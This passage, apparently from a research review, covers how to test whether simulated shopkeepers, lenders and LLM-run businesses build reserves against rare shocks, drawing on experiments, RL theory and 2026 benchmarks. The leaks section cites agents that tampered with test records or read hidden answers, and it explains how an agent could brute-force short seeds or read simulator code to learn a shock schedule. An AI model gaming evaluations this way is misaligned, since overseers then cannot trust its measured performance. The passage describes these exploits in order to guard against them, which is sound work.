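A shock also needs real effects in the program. If the screen announces that the bridge has fallen but flour still arrives the next morning, an agent that has seen this a few times should stop storing flour. One that keeps storing it may only be playing the part of a careful shopkeeper. Experiments with people give participants a reason to care about the outcome by paying them according to their choices, a method called *induced value*. A language-model agent isn't paid, but the program can make its losses persist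 and limit what it can do later.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, tested whether this matters with 540 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. The agents played in groups of four for eight periods. In each period, an agent could take between 0 and 36 units of material from a shared store that partly refilled. There were three conditions:

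- In A, the prompt explained what the materials were for, but nothing carried over to the next period.
- In B, each agent had a reserve of 50 units. Whatever it took went into the reserve, which lost 20 units every period, and the program permanently removed the agent if the reserve reached zero.
- In C, the agents read the same story as in A without the explanation of what happened to the materials.

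The persistent reserve changed how agents behaved at the end. In A, Claude agents took 17.7 units more in the last period than in the middle of the game, and Llama agents took 9.2 more. In B, these increases were 6.0 and 0.6.

Afterwards, Downes and colleagues asked the agents how much they would take if others took various amounts. When the others took little, Llama agents from condition B said they would take about 18 units, 12.1 fewer than those from condition A. Nova agents from B said they would take 8.8 fewer than those from A. Both models' answers had moved towards the amount an agent needed to stay solvent. Claude's answers did not differ between the two conditions.

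Many agents in B still failed to protect their reserves. The program removed 22 per cent of the Claude agents, 25 per cent of the Llama agents and 32 per cent of the Nova agents. To survive eight periods, an agent had to take at least 13.75 units per period on average, since $(8 \times 20 - 50)/8 = 13.75$. The Claude agents that failed averaged 13.4. At that rate, a reserve shrinks by 6.6 units per period and runs out in the eighth period.

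The agents could have taken more. The program granted every request in full, even when the store was empty, and what one agent took never affected another. But the prompt described a shared store, and the agents held back as though taking more would hurt the group. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a flaw. The prompt has to match the program, because otherwise a small reserve could mean either that the agent planned badly or that it believed the prompt.

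The experiment can't show which part of condition B made the difference, because B added the arithmetic, a running balance and the threat of removal all at once. Downes and colleagues suggest a control in which agents track the same reserve but can run out without being removed. Agents that the program had removed couldn't answer the later questions, so the later answers from B come only from survivors. The experiment also had no shocks. The cost was 20 units in every period and the agents knew it, so they needed a reserve only to cover a predictable expense.

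### Leaks and remedies

Hiding the draw takes more than leaving the date out of the prompt, because an agent can pick it up in other ways:

| Leak | What it can give away | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar dates | A run that starts in January 2020 will meet a pandemic | Number the days from the start of the run |
| Memorised history | How a replayed series of prices continues | Use invented events, or events from after the model's training |
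| Reused seeds | The day of the collapse, remembered from an earlier run | Draw new seeds for each round of testing |
| Tool names | A tool called "emergency supplier" suggests an emergency | Use neutral names, and offer the same tools in safe and risky towns |
| Scoring text | Points for "resilience" suggest that something will go wrong | State the actual goal, such as final cash |
| Readable simulator code | The whole schedule | Run the simulator where the agent cannot read its files |

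Removing dates may not be enough if the model can recognise the prices. Goel and colleagues avoided this problem in the news replay by using events from after the models' training data ended. This protection becomes less effective as developers train newer models, so the questions need to be replaced regularly. Goel and colleagues also kept their own dated copies of the articles, because they had found problems with the date filters of outside search services.

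Seeds are harder to handle because researchers have a good reason to reuse them. In *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiation between simulated countries, a fixed seed gives all the agents the same shocks so that the comparison is fair. But in its stress tests, the shocks always start in the first quarter of the first year. This leaves the agents almost no time to prepare, and an agent that remembered one run would know what was coming in the next. A designer can use the same seed for every agent in one comparison and a new seed for the next comparison.

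The seed should also be long. If it has only four digits and the agent has a copy of the program, the agent can simulate all 10,000 possible towns, keep those that match the sales so far, and look up when the bridge falls.

Agents do look for this kind of information. *BenchShield* (2026) cites cases in which agents tampered with a test's records or read hidden answers in coding, web and desktop benchmarks. In the news replay, Goel and colleagues therefore let agents read only their own workspace and the articles published so far, and blocked web access. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of software agents, draws its hidden answers after fixing all the public materials, so memorising those materials doesn't reveal them. That protection fails if someone accidentally puts the hidden files where the agent can read them.

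A designer can draw a shock schedule in the same way and then *seal* it by publishing a cryptographic hash of it before the run. The hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from the schedule but nobody can feasibly reverse. When the designer publishes the schedule afterwards, others can check that it never changed. If the schedule is just one date, however, someone could hash all ninety days and find the match, so the designer should add a long random string to the schedule before hashing it.

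An agent's developers can leak information too. If they know that the test involves bridge collapses, they may write "keep spare flour" into the agent's instructions. SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme behind the modified Monopoly games, guarded against this by hiding the changes from developers. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, by Holder, Eaves and colleagues, did the same when testing systems that recognise what people are doing at home from sensor readings. The tests introduced a change, such as visitors or failed sensors, at a random point between days 30 and 50. The systems weren't told whether a change would come or what kind it would be, and their developers learned what the changes were only after the evaluation.

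A random date inside a fixed window is partly predictable, because the chance of a change rises the longer one fails to occur, as it did for the building booms that lasted 8 to 12 orders. Suppose each day is equally likely and an agent has learned the window from earlier runs. If the shock hasn't happened yet, its chance of happening that day rises from 5 per cent on day 30 to certainty on day 50. Keeping this chance constant avoids the problem, especially if some runs contain no shock. Asking agents for forecasts during a run can help reveal any remaining leaks.

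Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, recommends introducing changes at random intervals so that agents don't anticipate them. In a test of reserves, however, agents need some reason to expect a shock, even though they shouldn't know when it will come.

The designer can provide that basis and still keep some *shock families* out of the earlier episodes. For example, the shopkeeper might experience bridge collapses and floods, then face a strike by the carters who deliver the flour. It has never seen a strike, but a reserve of flour helps in all three cases. If the shopkeeper also keeps a reserve in a town with no river, where floods and bridge collapses are impossible, it may have learned that deliveries can fail for other reasons. To rule out a fixed habit of storing flour, the researcher also needs a town where deliveries never fail and the shopkeeper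 has had time to learn this.

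## How agents learn from shocks that rarely come

An agent running a shop may never learn to keep a reserve, even if its simulated town contains all the evidence the agent needs. Reinforcement learning makes an agent repeat the choices that earned it more reward, but a reserve costs money in every episode and pays nothing back in most of them. When it does pay, the reward arrives long after the purchase.

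### When the data show only a loss

Suppose a reserve costs 10 coins an episode and saves 400 coins in the 5 per cent of episodes that contain a shock. It saves an average of 20 coins an episode, for a net gain of 10. Learning programs usually adjust an agent's policy after a batch of episodes. If a batch contains 20 episodes, the chance that none of them has a shock is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. In such a batch, the reserve loses 10 coins every episode, so the program makes the agent less likely to buy one.

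Larger batches make this mistake less common:

| Episodes in the batch | Chance of no shock | Chance that the reserve appears to lose money |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 36% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 3% |

In a batch of 100, the reserves cost 1,000 coins in total, so they need at least three shocks to pay for themselves. Such a batch almost always contains a shock, but often fewer than three. One misleading batch does little harm if the program makes only small adjustments, because keeping the reserve is still better on average over many batches.

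The table assumes that the simulator runs each episode twice, with and without the reserve, so the learner can see what the reserve was worth. An ordinary agent goes through each episode only once. If the reserve covers the whole shortfall, an agent that always holds one loses 10 coins in every episode, whether or not a shock comes. An agent that never holds one sometimes loses 400 coins, but it doesn't find out that a reserve would have prevented the loss. An agent therefore has to try both to learn which is better. If it holds a reserve in ten of its 20 episodes, the reserve looks worthwhile only if a shock hits one of the other ten, and there is a 60 per cent chance that none does.

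The delay causes a different problem, which larger batches can't fix. Suppose the agent buys the reserve on the first day and discounts rewards by $\gamma = 0.99$ a day. If the shock comes 30 days later, the 400 coins are worth 296 on the day of purchase, and the average gain falls from 10 coins to about 5. If the shock comes more than 68 days later, the reserve is no longer worth buying. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is six days. An agent that skips the reserve when the delay is past the limit has learned the right policy for its discount factor, even if the designer hoped it would buy.

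The learner also has to connect the reward with the purchase, although the agent has made dozens of other choices in between. In *Q-learning*, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

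Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. In the simplest version, each update passes information back by only one step. If flour proves useful on day 60, the agent first learns that it is good to have flour on day 59, then on day 58, and so on. The agent may need many shocks before the value of having flour reaches the day it bought the flour.

### Oversampling the shocks

A designer who controls the simulator can make shocks more common during training and then correct for the change. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to *edge computing*, in which a network operator runs a user's program on a nearby server and moves it as the user travels. If that server fails, the program stops unless the operator has already placed a backup on another one. Storing and moving backups uses resources, and in the experiments a server has only a 0.01 probability of failing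 in each time slot. Siew and colleagues argue that an agent training at this natural rate may decide that backups aren't worth the resources.

Let $\epsilon$ be the true probability of a failure and $\hat\epsilon$ the higher probability in the simulator. The program multiplies what the agent learns from each step by an *importance weight*:

$$w = \begin{cases} \epsilon/\hat\epsilon & \text{after a failure} \\ (1-\epsilon)/(1-\hat\epsilon) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

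In the earlier example, suppose the designer puts a shock in half of all episodes. A shock episode, in which the reserve gains 390 coins after its cost, then has a weight of $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$. A quiet episode, in which it loses 10, has a weight of $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. The weighted average is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 390 + 0.5 \times 1.9 \times (-10) = 10$$

This is the true gain, and the learner gets far more information from each batch. The chance that the reserve appears to lose money in a batch of 20 falls from 36 per cent to 6 per cent.

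Siew and colleagues' program estimates how much the failure states and the normal states each contribute to the value of the current state. It sets $\hat\epsilon$ to the failure states' share and updates it as the agent learns. With the gains and losses in the example, this rule would put shocks in about two-thirds of episodes.

Their method always includes the weights. According to the formula, without them the reserve would appear to gain 190 coins an episode instead of 10, and the agent would behave as though half of all episodes contained a shock. In the flour town, an agent that trained at a hazard of 0.05 would keep 40 sacks even where the true hazard was 0.01 and the best stock was zero. A researcher who didn't know how the agent had trained might attribute the extra stock to a cautious character rather than a false hazard. Calculating the weights also requires the true hazard, which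 the designer of a simulated town knows but the operator of real servers has to estimate.

In one test with nine servers, the agent learned to value a backup on a different server at about −15. It valued having no backup at −75 and a backup on the same server as the program, where one failure would stop both, at −81. When Siew and colleagues then ran trained agents with failures at their natural rate, the agent trained with oversampling had a lower average cost than agents trained without it, because its losses from failures were smaller even though its storage costs were higher.

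That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit for preparation. Siew and colleagues report that the other agents learned only a uniform or random policy and kept moving programs unnecessarily. These agents failed at the everyday task as well as at preparing for failures, so better training on normal days might have closed part of the gap.

### Training language models to manage stock

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen-3 4B, on the Beer Game, a classic business-school exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a supply chain. Each week, every business decides how much to order from the next one up the chain, and deliveries typically take two weeks. The businesses pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill. In this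 version, a separate copy of the model ran each business and had only local information.

Because of the delays, an order in week 3 can cause or prevent a shortage several weeks later. Long and colleagues tried four ways of assigning credit. The best judged each order by that business's own costs from the week of the order until the end of the game:

$$r_t = -\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} c_\tau$$

Here $c_\tau$ is the cost in week $\tau$ and $T$ is the last week. An order therefore gets credit for preventing later shortages, but no penalty for earlier costs.

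The training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), plays a group of games with the current model and compares them. It scores a decision by how its reward $r_i$ compares with rewards in the rest of the group:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

The program then makes decisions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. In the training games, customer demand varied randomly around an average that changed from game to game. The test used the standard Beer Game pattern, in which customers want 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. These are the results over 30 test games of 25 weeks each:

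| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 1,585 | 952 |
| Standard deviation as a share of average cost | 26% | 13% |
| Highest cost in any game | 2,847 | 1,353 |

Every game had the same demand, so the variation came from the model's own decisions. Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not reduce the variation. Long and colleagues conclude that the untrained model lacked a stable policy for managing stock, and that combining its answers couldn't produce one.

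Training a separate model for each business, scored only on that business's costs, left the chain with higher costs than no training. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of system-wide feedback. But the most successful version also scored each business on its own costs. It differed mainly in training one model shared by all four businesses, so pooling their experience may have mattered more than scoring them on the whole chain's costs.

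The experiment shows that a language model can learn to handle delayed costs, but it doesn't test whether the model can prepare for rare shocks. Demand varied in every training game, and the only sudden change in the test was one permanent rise in demand. The model could have lowered its costs by overreacting less to that rise, without building a reserve beforehand.

GRPO's scoring formula could also cause trouble if shocks were rare. Suppose half the episodes in a group hold the 10-coin reserve, and all of them share the same luck, so that either every episode has a shock or none does:

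| Group | How often it occurs | Rewards with and without the reserve | Score for holding the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 95% | −10 and 0 | −1 |
| Shock | 5% | −10 and −400 | +1 |

Holding the reserve gains 10 coins on average, but its average score is −0.9, so training would teach the agent not to hold it. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation makes a 10-coin difference count as much as a 390-coin difference. If the program only subtracted the group average, the average score would be +5 and training would favour the reserve.

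Drawing shocks separately for each episode helps only if the group is large. When the agent holds the reserve in half the episodes, the average score is about −0.5 in a group of 20 and slightly above zero in a group of 200. Matched worlds would make it harder for the agent to learn the reserve's value in this case, even though they make that value easier to measure.

### Learning from one life

An agent that starts with a good policy can also lose it during a quiet period. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026) simulated 50 households for 50 quarters. In each quarter, an employed household had a 6 per cent chance of losing its job, while an unemployed one received 47 per cent of its usual income and had a 39 per cent chance of finding work. Each household used a neural network to estimate the future value of its savings. The network's estimates initially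 closely matched those of a fully informed, rational household, and the network changed a little after every quarter.

In one experiment, two households began with the same savings, but one was employed for four quarters in a row and the other was unemployed throughout. The employed household came to spend more than the rational household at every level of savings. An employed household has about a 78 per cent chance of keeping its job for four quarters, so an ordinary run of good luck was enough to make this one less cautious.

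The unemployed household learned to spend less when its savings were low. After a bad quarter, its network lowered the estimated value of its current level of savings and changed the estimates for much higher levels by less. The estimated value then rose more steeply with savings, so each extra coin saved seemed worth more. But with high savings, this household spent more than the rational one. Its experience had changed its policy mainly for situations like those it had been through.

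Kaplowitz wanted to explain two findings about real American households. The first, from Malmendier and Shen, is that people who have been through more unemployment spend less than others with the same income and wealth. The simulated households showed the same effect, but only about a tenth as strongly. The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare because the simulation used quarterly periods and the household data came from every second year.

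The second finding, from Ganong and colleagues, is that unemployed people who received extra benefits in 2020 spent 53 per cent of the extra money if they had previously had little in the bank, and 29 per cent if they had had more. The simulation gave 50 and 34 per cent. But this close match depends on when Kaplowitz divided the households into richer and poorer. The simulated gap was 16 percentage points when they were divided at the start, 6 points when they were divided after 15 quarters, and close to zero when they were divided after 30.

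The simulated households have no explicit probability of losing their jobs, only an estimate of what savings are worth. Kaplowitz compared them with a household that overestimated the risk of unemployment by half and planned perfectly on that basis. Both kinds of household spent less overall, but the learners spent a larger share of any windfall. A simulated shopkeeper that saves more after a shock may therefore not have raised its estimate of the risk. Giving it unexpected money and measuring how much it spends may help show whether it has, or whether it has only come to value savings more.

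Limited memory makes these problems worse. Kuriksha (2021), in *An Economy of Neural Networks*, gave each simulated household a neural network that decided how much to save and a memory of only its recent past. Each period, the household reviewed some remembered episodes and worked out whether saving more or less would have left it better off. If it had spent freely one year and gone short the next, it adjusted its network to save more in similar situations. Each household lived for 100 periods, and a parent with the ideal policy made its decisions for the first 20.

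Many households still learned badly. Some ended up saving nothing, and others saved far too much. On average, their mistakes were as bad for them as losing about a tenth of their consumption. Children of poor parents usually knew how to manage small savings, but often handled large savings badly if they later became rich, and were more likely to end up saving too much. These households had an easier problem than a shopkeeper that has to learn the value of a reserve from a few bridge collapses, because their income changed all the time and they already knew their own preferences and how saving worked.

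Keeping old shocks in memory for longer would help, but if a program stores every episode with a shock and discards most of the quiet ones, an agent that learns from this memory can overestimate how often shocks occur. The program then needs importance weights, as it would if it had oversampled shocks in the simulator.

People face the same difficulty with small samples. Suppose a thousand people each see 20 episodes, and every episode has a 5 per cent chance of a shock. About 360 people will see no shock, 380 will see exactly one, which matches the true rate, and 260 will see two or more. So more people will underestimate the risk than overestimate it, even if they all reason perfectly from what they have seen. This may explain part of the underweighting of rare events that Horowitz and Plonsky describe, but it doesn't explain why people give these events even less weight just after one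 occurs.

Other human evidence suggests that personal history has a lasting effect. Kuriksha cites research showing that East Germans still expect higher inflation than West Germans do, and that people who have lived through better stock returns are more willing to take risks. A designer can avoid this dependence on personal history in simulated agents by having thousands of them share one policy, so that all learn from a shock that hits only one.

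### Learning how to learn about a town

An agent whose policy is shared across identical towns learns a single hazard. If the towns differ, the agent must learn to work out which kind of town it is in. In *meta-learning*, the designer trains an agent on many different worlds so that it can adapt quickly to a new one.

Suppose the designer generates 1,000 flour towns and runs each for 90 days. The daily hazard of a collapse is 0.01 in half the towns and 0.05 in the rest. Each town provides little evidence about collapses, but together they produce about 2,700. The agent can also learn across towns that late deliveries signal a risky town, so that in a new town it can start building a reserve before the first collapse.

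The agent learns to assume that risky towns are as common as they were in training. With equal numbers of safe and risky towns, the best stock was 27 sacks after twenty days without a collapse and no other evidence. If the designer makes 80 per cent of the training towns risky and doesn't correct for it, the agent will learn to hold 36 sacks on the same evidence.

After training, such an agent can adapt without any further change to its network. This is *in-context reinforcement learning*, the subject of a survey by Run and Ding (2026), *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. The agent's policy has the form

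$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$$

where $a_t$ is its action, $o_t$ is what it sees now, and $C_t$ is its *context*, such as recent events, stored memories or a written summary. The network's parameters, $\theta$, stay fixed, so the agent can adapt only through what is in the context. A language model that runs a shop from a growing record of past days is in the same position.

In a world that never changes, more context usually means more evidence. Run and Ding focus on worlds that do change, where old evidence can become misleading. They measure the value of a piece of context, $c_i$, by comparing the quality of the agent's decisions with and without it:

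$$\nu_t(c_i) = E\left[Q_t(s_t, a_t \mid C_t) - Q_t(s_t, a_t \mid C_t \setminus \{c_i\})\right]$$

Here $Q_t$ is the value of the agent's action under the rules that apply at time $t$. If $\nu_t(c_i)$ is negative, the agent would do better without that piece of context. By this measure, the age of a piece of evidence doesn't by itself determine whether it helps the agent.

An agent's context has limited room, and a simple way to save space is to keep only the latest events, which can leave out rare shocks. If the shopkeeper's context covers the last 20 days and the bridge has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each day, there is a 36 per cent chance that the context includes no collapse. The agent may then run down its reserve, even though the risk hasn't changed. A running total, such as "four collapses in 80 days", would preserve the evidence in a single line. But if the town replaces the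 bridge with a stronger one, that total becomes misleading. The agent should then stop relying on it, but keep it stored in case the town reopens the old bridge.

Run and Ding also propose a way to check whether an agent uses its context. The researcher shows it the same situation with two different histories and sees whether its behaviour changes in the right direction. For the flour shop, the morning screen would be identical, but one history would contain several late deliveries and the other none. If the agent orders the same amount of flour after both, its reserve probably comes from training.

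They warn against judging agents by average reward alone, because two agents can have similar averages even if one recovers immediately after a change and the other fails badly. They recommend before-and-after measures much like NovelGym's.

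## Whether language-model agents build reserves

In 2026, several research groups had language models run simulated businesses for six months to eleven years of simulated time. The businesses could run out of money, and conditions changed without notice. The models had not trained in these worlds, so any decision to build a reserve had to come from what they observed in the business or what they already knew about running one.

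### A lender heading for a downturn

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnterpriseArena, a simulated consumer-lending company where an agent serves as chief financial officer for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. If its cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

Each month, the agent can make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the bank balance or running a cash forecast. It must then choose between asking for new money, closing the books (which produces accurate, up-to-date accounts) and doing nothing. It therefore cannot ask for money in a month when it closes the books.

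New money arrives late, if it arrives at all. When the agent tries to sell shares, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = p_{\text{market}} \times 0.75^n$$

where $p_{\text{market}}$ depends on the mood of the stock market and $n$ is the number of earlier sales that succeeded. If $p_{\text{market}}$ is 0.8, the first sale has a 0.8 chance and the third only 0.45. Loans are easier to get but bring interest payments, and lenders refuse once debt reaches about 1.17 times the company's equity. A successful request brings in 70 to 100 per cent of the amount requested, after a delay of one to six months. A company that is losing $3 million a month therefore needs $18 million in hand to be sure of lasting until the money comes, and more if its first request might fail.

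The company's own results vary at random, but the wider economy always follows the real monthly record of interest rates, unemployment, share prices and similar figures from January 2015 to December 2025. The agent can look up past figures but not future ones. Han and colleagues replaced the dates with labels such as "Jan 2xx0", but a model might still recognise the period from the figures.

The models date from March 2026 or earlier. These are the averages over each model's runs, with two finance professionals for comparison:

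| Agent | Runs that survived | Months survived | Money raised ($ million) | Peak cash ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | 131 | 207.1 | 181.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 92.4 | 100.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | 61.9 | 54.2 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 25.9 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 68 | 26.7 | 52.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 | 31.3 | 56.2 |
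| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 50 | 9.1 | 43.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 50 | 11.4 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 1.7 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0% | 43 | 5.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 38 | 0 | 38.8 |

Han and colleagues say that only 16 per cent of the model runs survived, but they also give an average survival rate of 26 per cent. The higher figure averages the eleven models together with the humans. The models alone average 19 per cent. The 16 per cent matches 8 survivals in 50 runs, which would be five runs for each of the ten models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's 50 per cent survival rate can't come from five runs, and the spread of its scores fits two runs, one of which survived.

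Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from favourable to unfavourable. The experts had raised money aggressively in the first 20 months, and their cash peaked above $150 million. Qwen3.5-9B was the only model to build a comparable reserve. Han and colleagues conclude that the experts anticipated the downturn and that current models largely fail to anticipate or prepare for such changes.

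The buffers clearly helped, but the evidence for anticipation is weaker. Llama 3.3 70B never raised any money, and its companies lasted 38 months on average. A company that nobody rescues thus tends to fail around the time of the downturn anyway, and without a run in which the economy stays favourable, we can't tell how many of the failures the downturn caused. Those passive companies ran out of cash even though their balance had peaked at nearly $39 million, more than twice what they started with.

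The experts may also have known about the downturn before they played. Two professionals checked the simulator's full trajectories for realism, and they had the same 8 and 14 years of experience as the two who played. If they were the same people and did the checking first, they could have expected the downturn from the trajectories they checked.

Raising money early was also a good idea for someone who expected no downturn at all. The final score of a company that survives is

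$$\text{score} = 5 \times \text{last year's revenue} + \text{cash} - \$5{,}000 \times \text{enquiries}$$

The formula does not include the number of shares the company has sold. Selling shares brings no interest payments, so each extra dollar raised this way and left in the bank adds a dollar to the score. Cash made up 90 per cent of the experts' average score. The experts made only four or five requests to sell shares each. About three succeeded, bringing in nearly $70 million apiece. Qwen3.5-9B made about 16 requests per run and got about $24 million from each success. The chance of success falls with each earlier share sale, whatever its size, so a few large requests were the better plan with or without a downturn.

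Qwen3.5-9B, the model with the best reserve, seems to have begun building it in order to expand, not as a precaution. The reason it gave for its first request, in month 3, was that the loan portfolio was shrinking and "we need to grow the portfolio aggressively".

### Failing to foresee and failing to act

An agent can lack a reserve because it didn't expect to need one, or because it expected to need one and still didn't build it. Better forecasts can help only in the first case. Han and colleagues describe two failed runs in enough detail to look for evidence of either cause.

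In the first month, GPT-5.4 found that the company had lent out $65.9 million over the past year and got back only $13.8 million. It concluded that to survive, the company had to slow its growth or raise capital soon. Then it ran the forecasting tool with the default assumptions. The tool projected that cash would double within a year, and GPT-5.4 dropped its plan to raise money. It took no action for the next 27 months, and in most of them it didn't look up any information either.

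The forecast was accurate for a while. Cash reached $40.3 million in month 24, fell to $1.9 million by month 34, and recovered to about $15 million by month 52. GPT-5.4 almost completely stopped checking the accounts, even though the near miss should have made it more careful and the recovery gave it time to raise money. In month 58, it described cash as healthy at $6.3 million, which was the previous month's figure. The true balance was $0.55 million, and the company failed a month later. Even if GPT-5.4 had asked for money in month 57 and an investor had agreed, the chance of it arriving in time would have been at most one in three.

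GPT-5.4 also repeatedly cited avoiding shareholder dilution as a reason to wait, although the score doesn't account for dilution. Real finance officers worry about dilution, so the model may have been applying general business sense to a simulated world that didn't reward it.

Qwen3.5-397B was more active but also failed. It ran 45 cash forecasts in 34 months and never closed the books or opened the company's financial records. The forecasting tool lets the user assume a growth rate, and the model switched between 0.89, 2 and 3 per cent as though it were setting the company's strategy, but none of the three monthly actions sets a growth rate. While the model was aiming for 3 per cent growth, the loan portfolio shrank from $29.3 million to $27.5 million. It did not ask for money until month 33, when it had $261,000 left.

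Han and colleagues call this "analysis without action", but Qwen3.5-397B's case looks more like a failure to foresee trouble than a failure to act on it. The model relied on forecasts in which cash kept growing, and waiting made sense if those forecasts were right. Its mistake was to keep relying on them after the company's real cash had been falling for months. GPT-5.4's case is harder to classify, because the model identified the danger and then produced reasons to dismiss it.

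Online shops provide a clearer example of agents failing to act. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) had agents run up to four simulated shops for a year, starting with 100,000 yuan. An agent pays suppliers at once, but the money from a sale sits in escrow for nine days after shipping and then goes into a platform wallet. The agent has to move the money to the bank account before using it to pay bills. The shop goes bankrupt after ten mornings in a row with a negative bank balance.

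Across 90 runs, the bank balance was negative on 177 mornings. On 66 of them, the wallet already held enough money to cover the gap. The agents had a tool for transferring this money, and the program reminded them when the bank balance no longer covered the day's operating costs, but they didn't make the transfer in time. A test that measured only total savings would have counted these agents as prepared.

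Some agents can't foresee trouble because they don't look for information. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models run a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days and recorded what each agent looked up before placing an order or changing a price. GPT-5.5 consulted every important kind of evidence, such as demand, stock and supplier conditions, before 97 per cent of these decisions, and it completed all 180 days. Grok 4.3 never consulted every kind before a decision, and its best run lasted 58 days. Despite these checks, GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of 24,351, below its starting budget of 30,000. A hand-written policy with access to hidden data finished with 131,510.

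The supermarket's rent is 600 a day, so a store that neither bought nor sold anything could pay it for 50 days. Four of the seven models had no run longer than 73 days. They were losing their starting money almost as fast as an idle store would, so their problem was evidently more basic than a missing reserve. A larger reserve would have done little more than prolong their runs.

Limited memory makes these worlds harder. The lender's agent loses its conversation history at the start of each month and sees only its own recent notes. In the online shops, the program deletes the oldest messages when the record gets too long, and agents can keep up to 20 notes of their own. They used only 2.1 per cent of their tool calls for those notes, and Qwen3.5-Plus wrote none in five runs. An agent that doesn't record supply failures has little chance of estimating how often they happen.

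### A rival that catches up

The lender's economy worsens once, and the company is unprepared for it. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), first released in June 2026 and later revised to include newer models, simulates a software company, NovaMind, under pressure that builds throughout the run. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers and runs the company for 500 days. Its score is the cash it has at the end, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

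Conditions change in several ways that the agent can't see directly. Customers gradually become more or less sensitive to price and expect more quality, at different rates in different groups. The economy moves through a cycle with random disturbances, and the agent sees only delayed averages. Now and then, a rival improves its product, and the expectations of NovaMind's customers jump overnight. For most of the run, these jumps have a fixed daily probability once a minimum time has passed since the last one, and they tend to get larger over time.

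The size of a jump also depends on NovaMind's own success:

$$B = \max(B_{\text{random}},\; u H)$$

Here $B_{\text{random}}$ is a random draw and $H$ is how much of NovaMind's improvement to its general product the rival hasn't yet matched. The fraction $u$ is also random, between 0.2 and 0.5 in the standard version. If NovaMind is 10 points ahead, the rival's next jump will be at least 2 to 5 points. A lead in quality therefore works like a stockpile in RimWorld, which protects the colony but also attracts larger raids. Cash doesn't enter the formula, so holding it doesn't make the rival's jumps larger, but it doesn't keep customers either. Improvements made for one group of customers are harder for the rival to copy.

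Chen and colleagues gave each of 16 models three runs:

| Model | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Average days survived | Final cash in best run ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 462 | 12,630 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 294 | 11,314 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 378 | 2,399 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | 500 | 365 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 500 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 414 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 471 | 64 |
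| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 286 | 60 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2 | 377 | 54 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 500 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 419 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 401 | 33 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | 156 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 136 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 137 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 36 | 0 |

Twenty-five of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models ever finished with more money than they started with, and they had to spend heavily first. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before the spending began to pay off. Claude Opus 4.7 turned to saving much earlier. In its notes, it repeatedly recommended spending less, waiting and protecting cash, but even in its best run it lost 93 per cent of its money. A company with fixed costs and few customers can't protect its cash just by spending less.

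The safest models did not do best either. Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three runs but never finished with more than $365,000. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt twice, at around day 190, and made $11.3 million the third time. With the bankruptcies counted as zero, it averaged $3.8 million a run, over ten times Qwen 3.7 Max's best result. An owner who cared only about the average would choose GPT-5.6 Sol. Setting the balance to zero at bankruptcy encourages such gambles, since a company can't lose more than it has.

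A simple program without a language model did better than all the models. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on one group of customers, spent fixed amounts on development and advertising, and finished with $15.8 million. However, Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program on the same random seed they used for the models, and chose the best one. The program also looked up the most effective advertising channel in the simulator's own table, while the models had to work it out from sales data. The comparison is therefore hardly fair, but it does show that a steady plan could do well in this world.

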